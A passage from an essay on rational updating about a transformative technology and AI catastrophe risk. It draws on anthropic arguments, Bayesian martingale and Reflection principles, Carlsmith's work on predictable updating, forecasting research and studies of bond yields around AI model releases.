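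The lack of any sign of alien civilisations does not make an AI takeover on Earth unlikely. If humanity is the only technological civilisation in the observable universe, no other civilisation has been in a position to build an AI that could take over. There is also a selection effect. An AI expanding at nearly the speed of light would arrive soon after the first light from its engineering, so few observers would see one from a distance. If it reached a planet early enough, observers would never evolve there.

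### Whether there is a paradox

The filter argument is much less alarming if life might be very rare. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord make this case in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), named after the physicist Enrico Fermi's question about where the aliens are. As Xu summarises it, their uncertainty about how often life begins spans more than 200 orders of magnitude. Someone who replaces that range with a single best guess may expect a crowded galaxy, even though the evidence leaves a high chance that humanity is alone.

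Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 50% chance that life is so rare that nobody else is in sight. If life is common, she thinks there is a 10% chance that a late filter stops everyone and a 90% chance that someone spreads visibly. Her starting probability for a late filter is therefore 5%. The silence rules out visible neighbours, which raises that probability to only about 9%. But if she had started out 99% sure that life was common, the same silence would have raised it from about 10% to about 91%. On these assumptions, discovering that life arose independently on Mars would rule out the possibility that life is rare, leaving a late filter as the only explanation for the silence.

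This solution does not help someone who accepts self-indication. If a universe where life is common contains a million times as many civilisations like ours, that person must multiply the 5% by a million before comparing it with the 50%, which makes the late filter almost certain again.

Karnofsky thinks the best available analysis favours the view that intelligent life is rare. If so, humanity has already taken the least likely steps and is living at an extremely strange point in history, the start of the short period in which an empty galaxy fills up. He argues that every alternative is strange too. If the expansion begins in 100,000 years, humanity is still at almost the same point, because the delay is too small to see on a chart of the galaxy's history. Being certain that it will never happen requires great confidence about the limits of technology, the choices of all future people or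 the inevitability of extinction.

This is a good reply to people who reject a vast future because it sounds fantastic. It is less effective against a sceptic who only thinks expansion improbable. Karnofsky himself puts the probability that expansion never happens at more than 50%, so the view he calls wild is near-certainty that it won't happen, rather than ordinary doubt. He adds that signs of intelligent life elsewhere would change his mind considerably, because whatever had stopped other species from expanding would probably stop humanity too.

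### Learning that simulations are possible

News about technology can also change how likely a person should think it is that she is simulated. Bostrom's simulation argument starts from the idea that an advanced civilisation could run computer simulations of its ancestors detailed enough for the simulated people to be conscious. He concludes that at least one of three claims is true: civilisations like ours almost always go extinct before they can run such simulations, civilisations that are able to run them hardly ever do, or we are almost certainly living in one.

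Suppose 5% of civilisations survive long enough to run simulations, and each survivor simulates a thousand histories as populous as its own early history. There are then 50 simulated histories for every original one, so about 98% of people in Ruth's apparent situation are simulated. If she had thought such simulations impossible, she could have ignored this argument. Once she learns that T makes them possible, she has to raise her probability that civilisations die out early, that survivors generally have no interest in running simulations, or that she is simulated.

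Bostrom does not claim to know which of the three is true. Harris reports in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that Bostrom has put the probability that we are simulated at around 20%.

If Ruth is simulated, her own long-run future may be short, because whoever runs the simulation can switch it off and because simulating a civilisation that fills a galaxy would take far more computing power than simulating one planet. But her simulators' civilisation has survived, so a vast future exists somewhere. Whether she should be pleased depends on whether she cares about their future or only about her own world's.

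Xu, whose post draws on interviews with Carl Shulman, argues that the possibility of simulations undermines Grace's argument. A civilisation that spread widely could simulate far more people in Ruth's apparent position than all the young planets could hold. If it created a trillion times as many, self-indication would favour the simulation over a late filter by a trillion to one. Someone who accepts self-indication should therefore conclude that she is simulated, and has no strong reason to think that unsimulated civilisations usually fail. *Why Doomsday arguments are better than simulation arguments* recommends that people who favour self-sampling resist the conclusion that they are simulated, because they already have reason to think that few civilisations grow large enough to run many simulations.

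### Why philosophers disagree

Both assumptions have consequences that are hard to believe. Under self-sampling, Ruth's early position lowers even her prior for T, only because T makes a vast future more likely. If she started at 50%, the doomsday argument would lower it to about 41% before she read anything about T. Olum gives the example of a gambler who will spend her winnings on space colonies. The doomsday argument implies that her chance of winning is lower than the normal odds for fair dice.

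*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* discusses a more extreme case from Bostrom. Adam and Eve know that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants, and they have a sure way to conceive. They resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. If they are random members of the human race, they can be almost sure that a deer will soon appear, because otherwise billions of people will follow them, and a random human is very unlikely to be one of the first two. Bostrom accepts that Adam should expect the deer but denies that Adam causes it to come. The paper replies that Adam's confidence would be unreasonable whether or not he caused the deer to come, and that only the self-indication assumption avoids it.

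Self-indication also leads to an absurdity, which another of Bostrom's thought experiments illustrates. He imagines that physicists have narrowed the theory of everything down to two candidates, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells them they needn't run the deciding experiment, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as likely. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* finds the arguments for self-indication flawed or inconclusive, and concludes that critics of the doomsday argument need another reply. *The Noonday Argument* (2021) observes that the doomsday argument is just as presumptuous in the opposite direction, since it produces extreme certainty about things that nobody has observed.

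The choice of reference class is another problem for self-sampling. In another of Olum's examples, God creates ten humans if a coin lands heads, and ten humans and 990 chimpanzees if it lands tails. A human in this example should be nearly certain of heads if her reference class includes chimpanzees, but should stay at 50% if it doesn't. Her confidence about the coin could therefore depend on whether chimpanzees are clever enough to include, even though she already knows she isn't one. The same problem arises if the people of the vast future are digital minds very unlike Ruth. Excluding them from her reference class would block the doomsday argument, but she has no obvious rule for deciding whether to do so.

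Other philosophers refuse to treat anyone as a random sample. The statistician Radford Neal recommends that people update on everything they know, including all their memories. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) notes that this also cancels Leslie's version of the doomsday argument. But a bigger universe is more likely to contain someone with exactly Ruth's memories, so the method still favours worlds with many observers and does not solve the presumptuous philosopher problem.

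Xu and Shulman prefer Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, in which Ruth asks what everyone in her position should do instead of how likely she is to be one observer or another. That would help her decide how to vote on T, because she could consider the effects of everyone like her voting the same way. But she couldn't use it to work out how probable the vast future is, which she needs to know to judge whether the news is good.

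## How beliefs should move as news accumulates

Ruth needs to weigh her place in history only once, but news about T will keep arriving for years as prototypes succeed or fail and new companies start working on T. Although she cannot know in advance what the news will be, consistency limits how much and how often she can expect it to change her mind.

### Why today's probability is an average

Suppose Ruth is 50% confident that T is coming, and a laboratory will try to demonstrate a prototype tomorrow. She gives the demonstration a 60% chance of success if T is coming and a 20% chance if it is not. By Bayes' rule, a success would raise her probability for T to 75% and a failure would lower it to 33.3%. Her overall chance of seeing a success is 40%, so her probability tomorrow will on average be

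0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 33.3% = 50%

If someone updates by Bayes' rule, her probability today equals the expected value of her probability tomorrow. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a *martingale*. If she expected tomorrow's probability to average 60%, she would already have reason to be 60% confident. The expected value of the future follows the same rule, so if some possible news about T's arrival would raise it, other possible news must lower it.

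The rule still allows Ruth to predict the direction of a change. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election should be 99% sure that reading the result will raise her confidence. But it can rise by only one percentage point, and there is a 1% chance that it will fall by 99.

### Trusting a later self

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a stronger requirement, which he called Reflection. If Ruth supposes that she will be 70% confident in T tomorrow, then on that supposition she should be 70% confident today. Writing Cr₀ for her confidence in a claim A today and Cr₁ for her confidence tomorrow,

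Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r

The averaging rule is about what Ruth would believe if she updated correctly, whereas Reflection is about what she will actually believe, which makes it a bad guide for anyone who expects to reason badly. According to van Fraassen (1995), most of his critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who knew beforehand that he would lose his judgement when he heard the Sirens.

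*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) sorts the counterexamples into six kinds. In one, a person knows she will take a drug that makes people 99% confident they can fly by flapping their arms. In another, a person eating spaghetti knows she will later forget the meal and remember only that she has spaghetti one night in ten. Neither person should adopt her later opinion now.

Briggs concludes that Reflection applies only to people who are certain that they will update by Bayes' rule on true evidence. Everyone else should subtract the error they expect. Suppose you are 90% sure that a magician knows how a fair coin landed, and you know that he can convince you completely whether he knows or not. If he tells you it landed heads, you will be certain of heads. But the chance that he is right is only 95%, because he will guess correctly half the time when he doesn't know. You should therefore subtract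 five percentage points from your future confidence.

The exceptions do not always justify ignoring what one expects to believe later. Briggs also considers a scientist at a small university who thinks she has made a great discovery but knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt theirs within three months, for good reasons. If she expects the later evidence to be sound, Reflection applies to her. Ruth is in the same position if a prototype excites her and she knows that such excitement usually fades once engineers examine the details.

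### Predictable worry about AI

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined a common failure of this kind in his 2023 essay *Predictable Updating About AI Risk*. When a company releases a new AI system, such as GPT-4, many people who had not worried about AI destroying humanity become much more worried. This makes sense if the system is better than they expected. But someone who expected AI to improve this fast should already have taken the improvement into account before the release.

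Carlsmith had made the mistake himself. He first heard about the risk from AI in 2013, and laughed. Arguments later persuaded him to take it seriously, but he could picture a nuclear war much more easily than an AI disaster, and he still expected ordinary life at a gut level. He compares this to young men enlisting with the knowledge that some of their friends will die, but still being unprepared for the trenches.

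In April 2023 he read about an experiment in which 25 artificial agents lived in a simulated town and arranged a Valentine's Day party. He noticed that he felt instinctively more inclined to take seriously the idea that he was in a simulation himself. Yet if asked a year earlier, he would have said that researchers were very likely to run such an experiment.

He shows how the error affects probabilities by imagining a future model, GPT-6, which was still hypothetical when he wrote. Suppose someone gives it an 80% chance of being frighteningly clever. If it is, she would put the risk of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Her overall estimate should be

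0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

But while the model is still far off, she may not feel how alarming it would be, and may use 20% instead of 50%. Her overall estimate is then only 18%. When the model arrives and is as clever as she expected, her estimate jumps to 50%.

She can also lose money this way. Before the model arrives, she thinks a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe would be worth $20 if the model turned out frighteningly clever, so she should be willing to sell it for $30 on that condition. Once the model is out and proves that clever, she values the same ticket at $50, so she should be willing to buy it back at a loss. Van Fraassen used bets of this kind to defend Reflection. Briggs replies that they can reveal self-doubt rather than inconsistency, since a person who knows she will later misjudge the odds is not contradicting herself now.

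People should not always adopt now the estimate they expect to hold later. Someone with a phobia of flying who knows she will overestimate the chance of a crash once she is on the plane should not raise her estimate before she leaves home. Carlsmith generally trusts his later self about AI, because he will have seen more by then. He is right to do so when a new system reveals how such machines behave, but less clearly right when it is only more vivid. A charming voice or a lifelike face could make Ruth feel that a machine is conscious or dangerous without giving her much evidence of either.

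### How far worry can rise

Even a person who trusts her later self completely cannot expect her worry to grow without limit. Suppose Ruth puts the probability of a catastrophe at 1%. Let q be the chance that she will ever reach 10%, and imagine that she stops reading the news as soon as she does. Her final probability is then at least 10% in those cases and at least zero in all the others. Since the average has to be 1%,

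q × 10% ≤ 1%

and q is at most 10%. In general, nobody should think there is more than a 1 in x chance that her probability will ever be x times what it is now.

This limit is demanding for people with very low estimates. Carlsmith quotes a figure of about 1 in 5 million from Thorstad, the critic of the time of perils hypothesis. Someone who held that estimate could give at most a 1 in 50,000 chance that it would ever rise to 1%. (Thorstad has since called the figure too generous, and he doubts that estimating the risk at all is methodologically sound.) The same limit applies to a sceptic who is waiting for a respected journal to publish the case for worry. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that one will, and that publication would raise her estimate to 1%, her estimate must already be at least 0.1%. The limit is just as strict for pessimists. Someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe must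 be at least 99% sure that her confidence will never fall to 99%.

The second limit applies when catastrophe can come only through T. Suppose Ruth thinks T has an 80% chance of arriving and a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. Writing C for catastrophe,

P(C) = P(T) × P(C | T) = 0.8 × 5% = 4%

Suppose someone thinks a technology, T, has an 80% chance of arriving, and that the risk of catastrophe is 5% if it arrives and zero if it doesn't. Her overall estimate of the risk is then 4%. Learning that T is coming would multiply this by 1/P(T), or 1.25, raising it to 5%, while learning that T is not coming would reduce it to zero. So she can be 80% sure that she will become more worried, even though she thinks a catastrophe very unlikely, but confirmation of T's arrival can add only one percentage point to her estimate.

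Carlsmith gives a similar example, which he credits to the AI researcher Katja Grace. A boat is heading down a river towards a probable waterfall. If there is no waterfall, the passengers will see a sign halfway along that says so. They expect to see no sign and become more frightened, but they also expect to survive, because most waterfalls on the river are small.

The factor of 1/P(T) is large only for people who thought T unlikely. With a 10% prior for T, the risk would start at 0.5% and rise tenfold to 5%. In Ruth's original table the factor is smaller than 1/P(T), because some catastrophes happen without T. Her prior for T was 50%, so 1/P(T) is 2, but learning that T will arrive raises her probability of catastrophe from 15% to 20%, a factor of 1.33.

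Carlsmith's own earlier estimate shows how useful the second limit can be. In 2021 he put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI systems would exist by then at 65%. Dividing the first number by the second gives a risk of about 7.7% if the systems arrive. He soon realised that he would be much more frightened than a 7.7% risk would justify in a world full of such systems, and he more than doubled his estimate. He could have found the mistake when he published by doing this calculation.

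He also suggests that people should usually expect to move towards what they already believe, so a sceptic who keeps growing more worried has a reason to check her reasoning. This is true on average. In the prototype example, Ruth's probability for T tomorrow averages 58.3% if T is coming and 41.7% if it is not. But the usual change can still be away from the truth. Someone who thinks a disaster will strike without warning before 2050, or never, should become a little calmer every year, even if it is about to strike.

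### How often beliefs should move

Some people who follow AI closely report that their estimates swing from week to week. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, work out how much of this movement is reasonable. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero when someone is certain either way. For a person who updates by Bayes' rule, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

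The proof takes only a few lines. Let p₀ be today's probability and p₁ tomorrow's. Because p₁ averages p₀,

expected value of (p₁ − p₀)² = expected value of p₁² − p₀²

The expected fall in uncertainty is p₀ − p₀² minus the expected value of p₁ − p₁². The expected value of p₁ is p₀, so those terms cancel and leave the same expression, the expected value of p₁² minus p₀². Adding this up over the days gives the result for any stream of news.

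Someone who starts at 20% and eventually learns the truth therefore has an expected movement of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If all her changes are ten points, each contributes 0.1², or 0.01, so she should expect 16 of them. If she instead learns everything at once, she has a 20% chance of jumping to 100%, which contributes 0.64, and an 80% chance of falling to zero, which contributes 0.04, so her expected movement is again 0.16.

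If all the changes are of one point, the expected number is 1,600. Kwa's *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* starts from 50%, where the expected number is 2,500, or four or five changes a week if the evidence arrives evenly over ten years. A reply on the same page points out that the evidence may not arrive evenly. Suppose the 50% chance of disaster is spread equally over the next ten years and nobody gets any warning. In a typical week, the estimate then falls by only about a tenth of a point. Kwa and the critic agreed that frequent small changes can be reasonable, but that nobody should aim for a particular number of them. The average can also mislead, because someone who starts at 1% and moves in one-point steps will take 99 steps on average, but has an even chance of taking only one, down to zero.

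Repeated swings between the same two numbers are harder to defend. A consistent person at 20% has at most a two-thirds chance of ever reaching 30%. From 30%, she has at most a seven-eighths chance of ever falling back to 20%, because her confidence that the claim is false would have to rise from 70% to 80%. The chance of ten round trips is therefore at most (2/3 × 7/8)¹⁰, or about 0.5%. Anyone whose estimate goes back and forth like this every week is probably reacting to her mood or to whichever argument she read last.

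People do seem to change their beliefs too much. Augenblick and Rabin studied more than 3,000 forecasters who answered nearly 300 questions about world politics between 2011 and 2014, and found that their beliefs moved about 20% more than the reduction in their uncertainty could justify. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. Readers of technology news see a lot of weak evidence, so they may change their expectations too much with each product launch and too little when something important happens.

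Ruth's expectation for the whole future can swing more widely than a probability, because value isn't limited to the range from 0 to 1. On average, the squared changes in her expectation add up to the fall in the variance of the outcomes, meaning their average squared distance from the mean. With the numbers in her original table and a 50% prior for T, the variance is about 1,676. Learning whether T will arrive would move her expectation up or down by 8.55 points, which removes about 73 (8.55 squared), or 4% of the variance. The other 96% comes from uncertainty about which future will follow, with or without T. If she could live to see which one does, she should expect that news to move her expectation far more than news that T is coming.

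### Surprises in the same direction

Forecasters can follow every rule described so far and still be surprised by fast progress year after year, because the averaging rule uses their own probabilities, which may rest on a mistaken picture of the world. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and Ruth starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely. Her forecast of heads on the next toss begins at 50%. By the rule of succession, it will average 66.7% after ten tosses and 69.6% after a hundred. Someone who knew the bias could predict this rise, but Ruth has no reason to expect it at the start.

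A person can learn a coin's bias quickly, but learning about slow trends can take many decades, as Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2022) show in *Learning About the Long Run*. Between 1981 and 2019, professional forecasters looking a year ahead overestimated the interest rate on short-term US government debt by an average of 0.7 percentage points. An overestimate in one quarter also made another more likely in the next. Economists have often taken such patterns as proof of irrationality.

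Farmer and colleagues built a model of a forecaster who updates perfectly by Bayes' rule but does not know how interest rates behave. Some changes in the rate are permanent, but most of the movement from one quarter to the next is temporary, so it contains little information about the permanent part. The forecaster starts in 1951 thinking that large permanent changes are unlikely, which was reasonable after a long history of gold and silver money and fairly stable rates. Interest rates then rose for decades and later fell for decades, and the forecaster made much the same errors as real forecasters.

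In a separate simulation, where the true process was known, forecasters who initially expected too little persistence erred in the opposite direction from those who expected too much. Forecasters whose initial beliefs were centred on the truth showed no such pattern. Even after 70 years of data, those who started with wrong beliefs were still far from the truth.

The long-run effects of technology are harder to learn about than interest rates because nobody has seen a completed case. Monthly results from AI laboratories may be strong evidence about next month's results but very weak evidence about the next thousand years. Two careful people could therefore read the same news all their lives and still disagree about the far future because they started with different priors.

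This partly excuses forecasters whose errors all run in the same direction. They should still change how they forecast, because repeated errors in one direction are evidence about the trend. Someone surprised five times by fast progress should give more weight to models in which progress is fast.

### What a report says about T

Ruth has so far treated "T is coming" as a single piece of news. She may learn from a real report that T is feasible, that it is near, who will build it, or how carefully they will work. Some of these facts can raise her expectations for the long-run future while others lower them.

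Suppose T is worth 45 points if its builders are careful and 14 if they rush, and she thinks each equally likely. The average is 29.5, as in her table. Learning only that T will arrive raises her expectation from 20.95 to 29.5. If she also learns that the builders are rushing, her expectation is 14, which is 6.95 points lower than before she heard any news. She would still prefer a rushed T to no T, since the future without T is worth 12.4, but the news is bad overall because it rules out a careful T.

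How T is built also affects how far worry can rise. In the case where catastrophe comes only through T and the risk given T is 5%, that 5% might be an average of 2% with careful builders and 8% with rushed ones. News of a rushed T would then double the original 4% risk to 8%, while confirmation of T alone would raise it only to 5%. Ruth had a 40% chance of hearing that T was rushed, which is within the 50% limit on the probability of any doubling.

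Timing is the least straightforward of the four. Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compared futures in which AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, 2035 or 2045. Two of them separately estimated how valuable the future would be if AI does not take over. Each did this by multiplying the chances that the world avoids an extreme concentration of power, that it avoids other catastrophes, that people with good enough values have influence, and that those people reason well about how to use it.

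| Year of full automation | One researcher's estimate | The other's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Both researchers expect the long-run future to go better if advanced AI arrives in 2035 than in 2027 or 2045. An early date leaves institutions little time to prepare, and one of the researchers thinks it makes a coup in the United States more likely. A late date means more years of exposure to dangers such as war and engineered pandemics before advanced AI can help to control them. It also gives China more influence, which the researchers expect to make a concentration of power more likely. So by their estimates, it is good news if the expected date moves from 2045 to 2035, but bad news if it then moves to 2027.

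The Forethought researchers call their work rough and say some of the numbers are guesses. The two columns differ by a factor of about four, and the low figures for 2045 depend heavily on a political judgement about China that other people would dispute. The table also leaves out the risk of AI takeover. The researchers think this risk is probably lower on longer timelines, because more people will have worked on the problem and progress at the critical stage is likely to be slower. But they note that today's systems absorb a good deal about human values from human writing, and a later kind of AI might not.

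These estimates show why T arriving sooner than expected can be good or bad news, though they do not settle how Ruth should feel about it. The cause of the earlier arrival also matters. Either a discovery that makes T easier to build safely or a race between two governments could bring it forward by ten years.

### Selected reports, repeated reports and old evidence

To apply Bayes' rule, Ruth needs the probability that she would hear a report, which can be very different from the probability of the event it describes. Suppose ten laboratories each try to demonstrate a prototype, with the same chances of success as before, and newspapers mention only that at least one has succeeded. At least one success is almost certain if T is coming, but the chance is still about 89% if it is not. The Bayes factor is only 1.12, so the report raises Ruth's probability from 50% to about 53%, compared with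 75% for a single demonstration that she had decided beforehand to watch. Silence would be far more informative, because if she knew that newspapers would cover any success, hearing of none should lower her probability to about 0.1%.

The same correction applies to frightening stories. Journalists have good reason to report the one AI system in a thousand that deceives its users. Such a story shows that deception is possible, but Ruth needs to know how many systems behaved well before she can say how common it is.

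Ruth can also go wrong by counting the same evidence more than once. If three newspapers describe the same successful demonstration and she treats each report as separate evidence with a Bayes factor of 3, she multiplies her odds by 27 and reaches 96%. The correct figure is only slightly above 75%, because the extra reports only make it less likely that the first paper invented the story. Double counting is harder to notice with expert opinion. If Ruth raises her estimate because a hundred researchers have signed a warning, and raises it again after reading the argument that persuaded them, she has used much of the same evidence twice. A second laboratory that repeats the experiment with its own equipment does give her new evidence.

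People sometimes change their minds without any news, because they work out a consequence of something they already knew. Ruth may have known for years that AI systems improve steadily with more computing power, without working out what this implies for T. Bayes' rule assumes that she has already drawn every conclusion from what she knows, which no real person has done. Her case differs from that of someone who meets a possibility she had never conceived of, because Ruth already knows all the relevant facts but has not put them together.

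She can find some of these gaps before the next announcement by writing down what she expects to hear and how worried she would be if she heard exactly that. If she would be much more worried than her present estimate allows, she should change the estimate now. She should also avoid counting the same argument twice by becoming more worried each time she rereads it. Grace suggested to Carlsmith that people can keep only part of their evidence in mind at once, so their estimates vary with what they are thinking about. If so, the average of her estimates over several weeks would be a better guide than her latest one.

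If Ruth decides that her earlier estimate was careless, this bookkeeping gives her no reason to stick to it. She should move straight to the best figure she can now defend, even if her earlier self would have called such a large change almost impossible. Carlsmith imagines someone who, when pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato, says 1 in 10⁵⁰ and a moment later 1 in 10⁴⁰. The second answer is ten billion times the first, but the change shows only that the person made up both numbers on the spot.

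## How markets and forecasters have revised their expectations

Bond traders and public forecasters leave dated records of what they expect, which show how some people have responded to news about advanced AI. Most of these records concern when advanced AI will arrive or what it will do to the economy over a few decades, so they provide much less evidence about expectations for the long-run future.

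### Why abundance and extinction both raise interest rates

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that long-term real interest rates (interest rates minus expected inflation) should show whether investors expect transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer later save less now, because an extra dollar will matter less to them then. People who don't expect to be alive later also save less. Either way, savings become scarcer and borrowers have to offer higher rates.

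Suppose someone is deciding whether to save one more dollar for a year. Let u′(C₀) be what an extra dollar of spending is worth to her now, and u′(C₁) what it will be worth next year. Write β for the weight she gives to next year's wellbeing relative to this year's, s for her chance of surviving the year, and r for the real interest rate. Saving the dollar costs her u′(C₀) today and gives her 1 + r dollars next year if she is alive. She has no reason to change her savings when the two sides balance:

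u′(C₀) = β × s × (1 + r) × u′(C₁)

In a common version of the model, doubling a person's spending halves the value of an extra dollar to her. If her spending grows at a rate g, the condition becomes

1 + r = (1 + g) / (β × s)

If an investor has a discount factor (β) of 0.99 and expects 1% growth and no risk of extinction, the interest rate (r) is about 2%. If she comes to expect 3.1% growth, the rate rises to 4.1%. It also rises to 4.1% if she still expects 1% growth but sees a 2% yearly risk of extinction, so the rate alone can't show whether investors expect faster growth or fear extinction. Chow and colleagues define a successful AI transformation as growth above 30% a year, and growth of 30% would push the rate to about 31%.

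Uncertainty works in the opposite direction, because people save more when they fear a bad year. If growth follows a standard bell curve with variance Var (in logarithms),

r = ρ + g/σ − Var/(2σ²)

where ρ combines impatience with the risk of extinction, and σ measures how readily people accept spending that varies over time. With σ at 0.5, an extra percentage point of expected growth adds two points to the interest rate. If the same news makes growth uncertain by ten percentage points (one standard deviation) where it had been certain, it takes two points off again, and the rate doesn't move.

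Chow and colleagues mention other exceptions. If people care only about how their spending compares with their neighbours', a boom that enriches everyone equally gives them no reason to save less. The same is true if AI keeps inventing new goods, so that extra money stays as valuable to people as it is now. The prospect of extinction would still raise interest rates in both cases.

They also test the link between growth and interest rates using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and professional forecasts covering 89 countries. Higher real rates tend to come before faster growth. But the American series begins only in 1999, so its 20-year periods nearly all overlap, and earlier studies that used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation often found a weak or negative link. None of these countries has grown at close to 30% a year, so the prediction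 for transformative AI extends the pattern far beyond the growth rates in the data.

### What low rates rule out

In the 2023 essay *AGI and the EMH*, Chow and colleagues pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Three years later, interest rates still did not reflect Silicon Valley's expectations of growth. Halperin discusses why in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March.

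I think low rates rule out less than this suggests. At a real rate of 2%, a bond that pays $100 in 30 years, after inflation, costs about $55. If investors saw a 10% chance that by then they would be either dead or so rich that $100 would mean nothing to them, they would pay 10% less, just under $50, and the yearly return would rise only to 2.4%. If they saw a 50% chance, it would rise to 4.4%. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors do not confidently expect a transformation within 30 years, but the other things that move long-term rates could easily hide the effect of a 10% chance.

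### Bond yields around AI releases

Long-term rates also respond to government borrowing, central banks and ageing populations, so their level is a blunt instrument. Changes around the dates of AI news are more informative. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, studied 15 release dates in 2023 and 2024 for models from five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They compared the yields on US government bonds 15 trading days before each release and 15 trading days after it. (A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at today's price and keeps it until it matures.)

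Long-term yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average, enough to raise the price of a bond with a single payment in 30 years by about 3.5%. To test whether chance could explain the fall, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 random sets of dates from the same two years. Only about 2% of these sets produced a change as extreme for 20-year bonds. They had expected unusually large moves with no consistent direction, but found moves of ordinary size that were mostly downwards.

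The July 2026 revision, now called *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025 and excludes releases by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Yields still fall, by more than 0.10 percentage points at some maturities, and remain lower about six weeks after a release. The revision also sorts releases by whether Metaculus users' median forecast for the arrival of a general AI system moved earlier, as it did around 17 releases, or later, as it did around 13. The fall in yields is concentrated around the 17 releases, and yields changed little around the other 13.

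The table shows how often chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong, after adjusting for the number of bonds tested. The random-dates test assumes that companies could have released their models on any trading day of the year. The shifted-series test avoids that assumption by sliding the whole record of yields forwards and backwards against the release dates.

| Releases and window | Random-dates test | Shifted-series test |
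|---|---|---|
| All releases, 15 trading days each side | 3.9% | 8.0% |
| All releases, 30 trading days each side | 13.2% | 15.0% |
| Releases with earlier Metaculus dates, 15 days each side | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Releases with earlier Metaculus dates, 30 days each side | 4.0% | 12.0% |

This evidence is respectable, but the sample is small. Dropping any one release leaves the results much the same, but dropping certain sets of two or three makes them statistically insignificant. More than half of the releases came in 2025, so their windows overlap heavily. Yields also begin to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release, which early access for a few outside testers does not obviously explain. The evaluation group METR, for example, had GPT-4.5 only a week before the public did.

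### What the fall in yields might mean

On the simple theory, falling yields mean investors expect slower growth, or think extinction and boundless wealth have both become less likely. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release would have lowered expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. They find little evidence that greater uncertainty explains the fall in yields.

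Added up over 30 releases, these numbers imply that investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome fell by 2.9 percentage points, which is hard to believe. Unless other news kept raising that estimate between releases, it must have started at 2.9% or higher, which amounts to a chance of at least nearly 60% over 30 years. Investors who expected that would not have produced the low interest rates that Chow and colleagues observed.

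Bond prices also provide direct evidence that a lower chance of extreme outcomes doesn't fully explain the market's reaction to the releases. An ordinary government bond and an inflation-protected one with the same maturity date would both be worthless to their owners if humanity were extinct or nobody needed money, so a change in the probability of either outcome should move both prices by the same proportion. But around the releases, ordinary bonds with maturities of nine years or more rose in price relative to inflation-protected ones.

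Economists have since proposed several ways in which good news about AI could lower yields. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a model by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the return on safe assets falls nearly to zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may expect to become poorer. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), assumed that households would control AI labour in proportion to their wealth when it arrived, and in that model interest rates rose substantially beforehand. Two models by the same economist therefore give opposite predictions, which is a good reason not to read too much into whether rates rise or fall. Another proposal is that AI enriches people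 who are already wealthy and save much of what they gain, which increases demand for safe bonds.

Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig focus instead on the borrower, the U.S. government, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. When the American economy grows faster, tax revenue rises much more than spending, so the government is better able to pay its debts. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt. If they are right, investors who bid up Treasury bonds when a new AI model is released are optimistic about growth. But the price of insurance against an American default mostly did not move around the releases, and the gap between corporate and government yields did not widen, though one would expect it to if only the government had become safer.

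*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) extends the study to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Andrews and Farboodi report that yields rise around the releases of these models. Who owns the gains could perhaps explain this, since it is harder for one company to profit from an open model. I don't see how growth alone could explain it, unless investors think that open and closed models affect growth in opposite ways.

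None of these accounts easily explains why yields fail to rise when Metaculus dates move later. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the 13 releases counted as disappointing were not really bad news. Metaculus users' probability that human-level AI would exist before 2040 still rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around those releases, compared with 1.3 points around the others.

So the bond studies give Ruth fairly good evidence that investors pay attention to AI progress, and almost none about whether they welcome it.

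### Share prices in a technological revolution

Andrews and Farboodi found that the S&P 500 index and the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia moved around releases much as they did around random dates. Theory is also less helpful for predicting share prices. Faster growth raises future profits, but it also raises interest rates, which makes those profits worth less today, and a risk of extinction lowers share prices.

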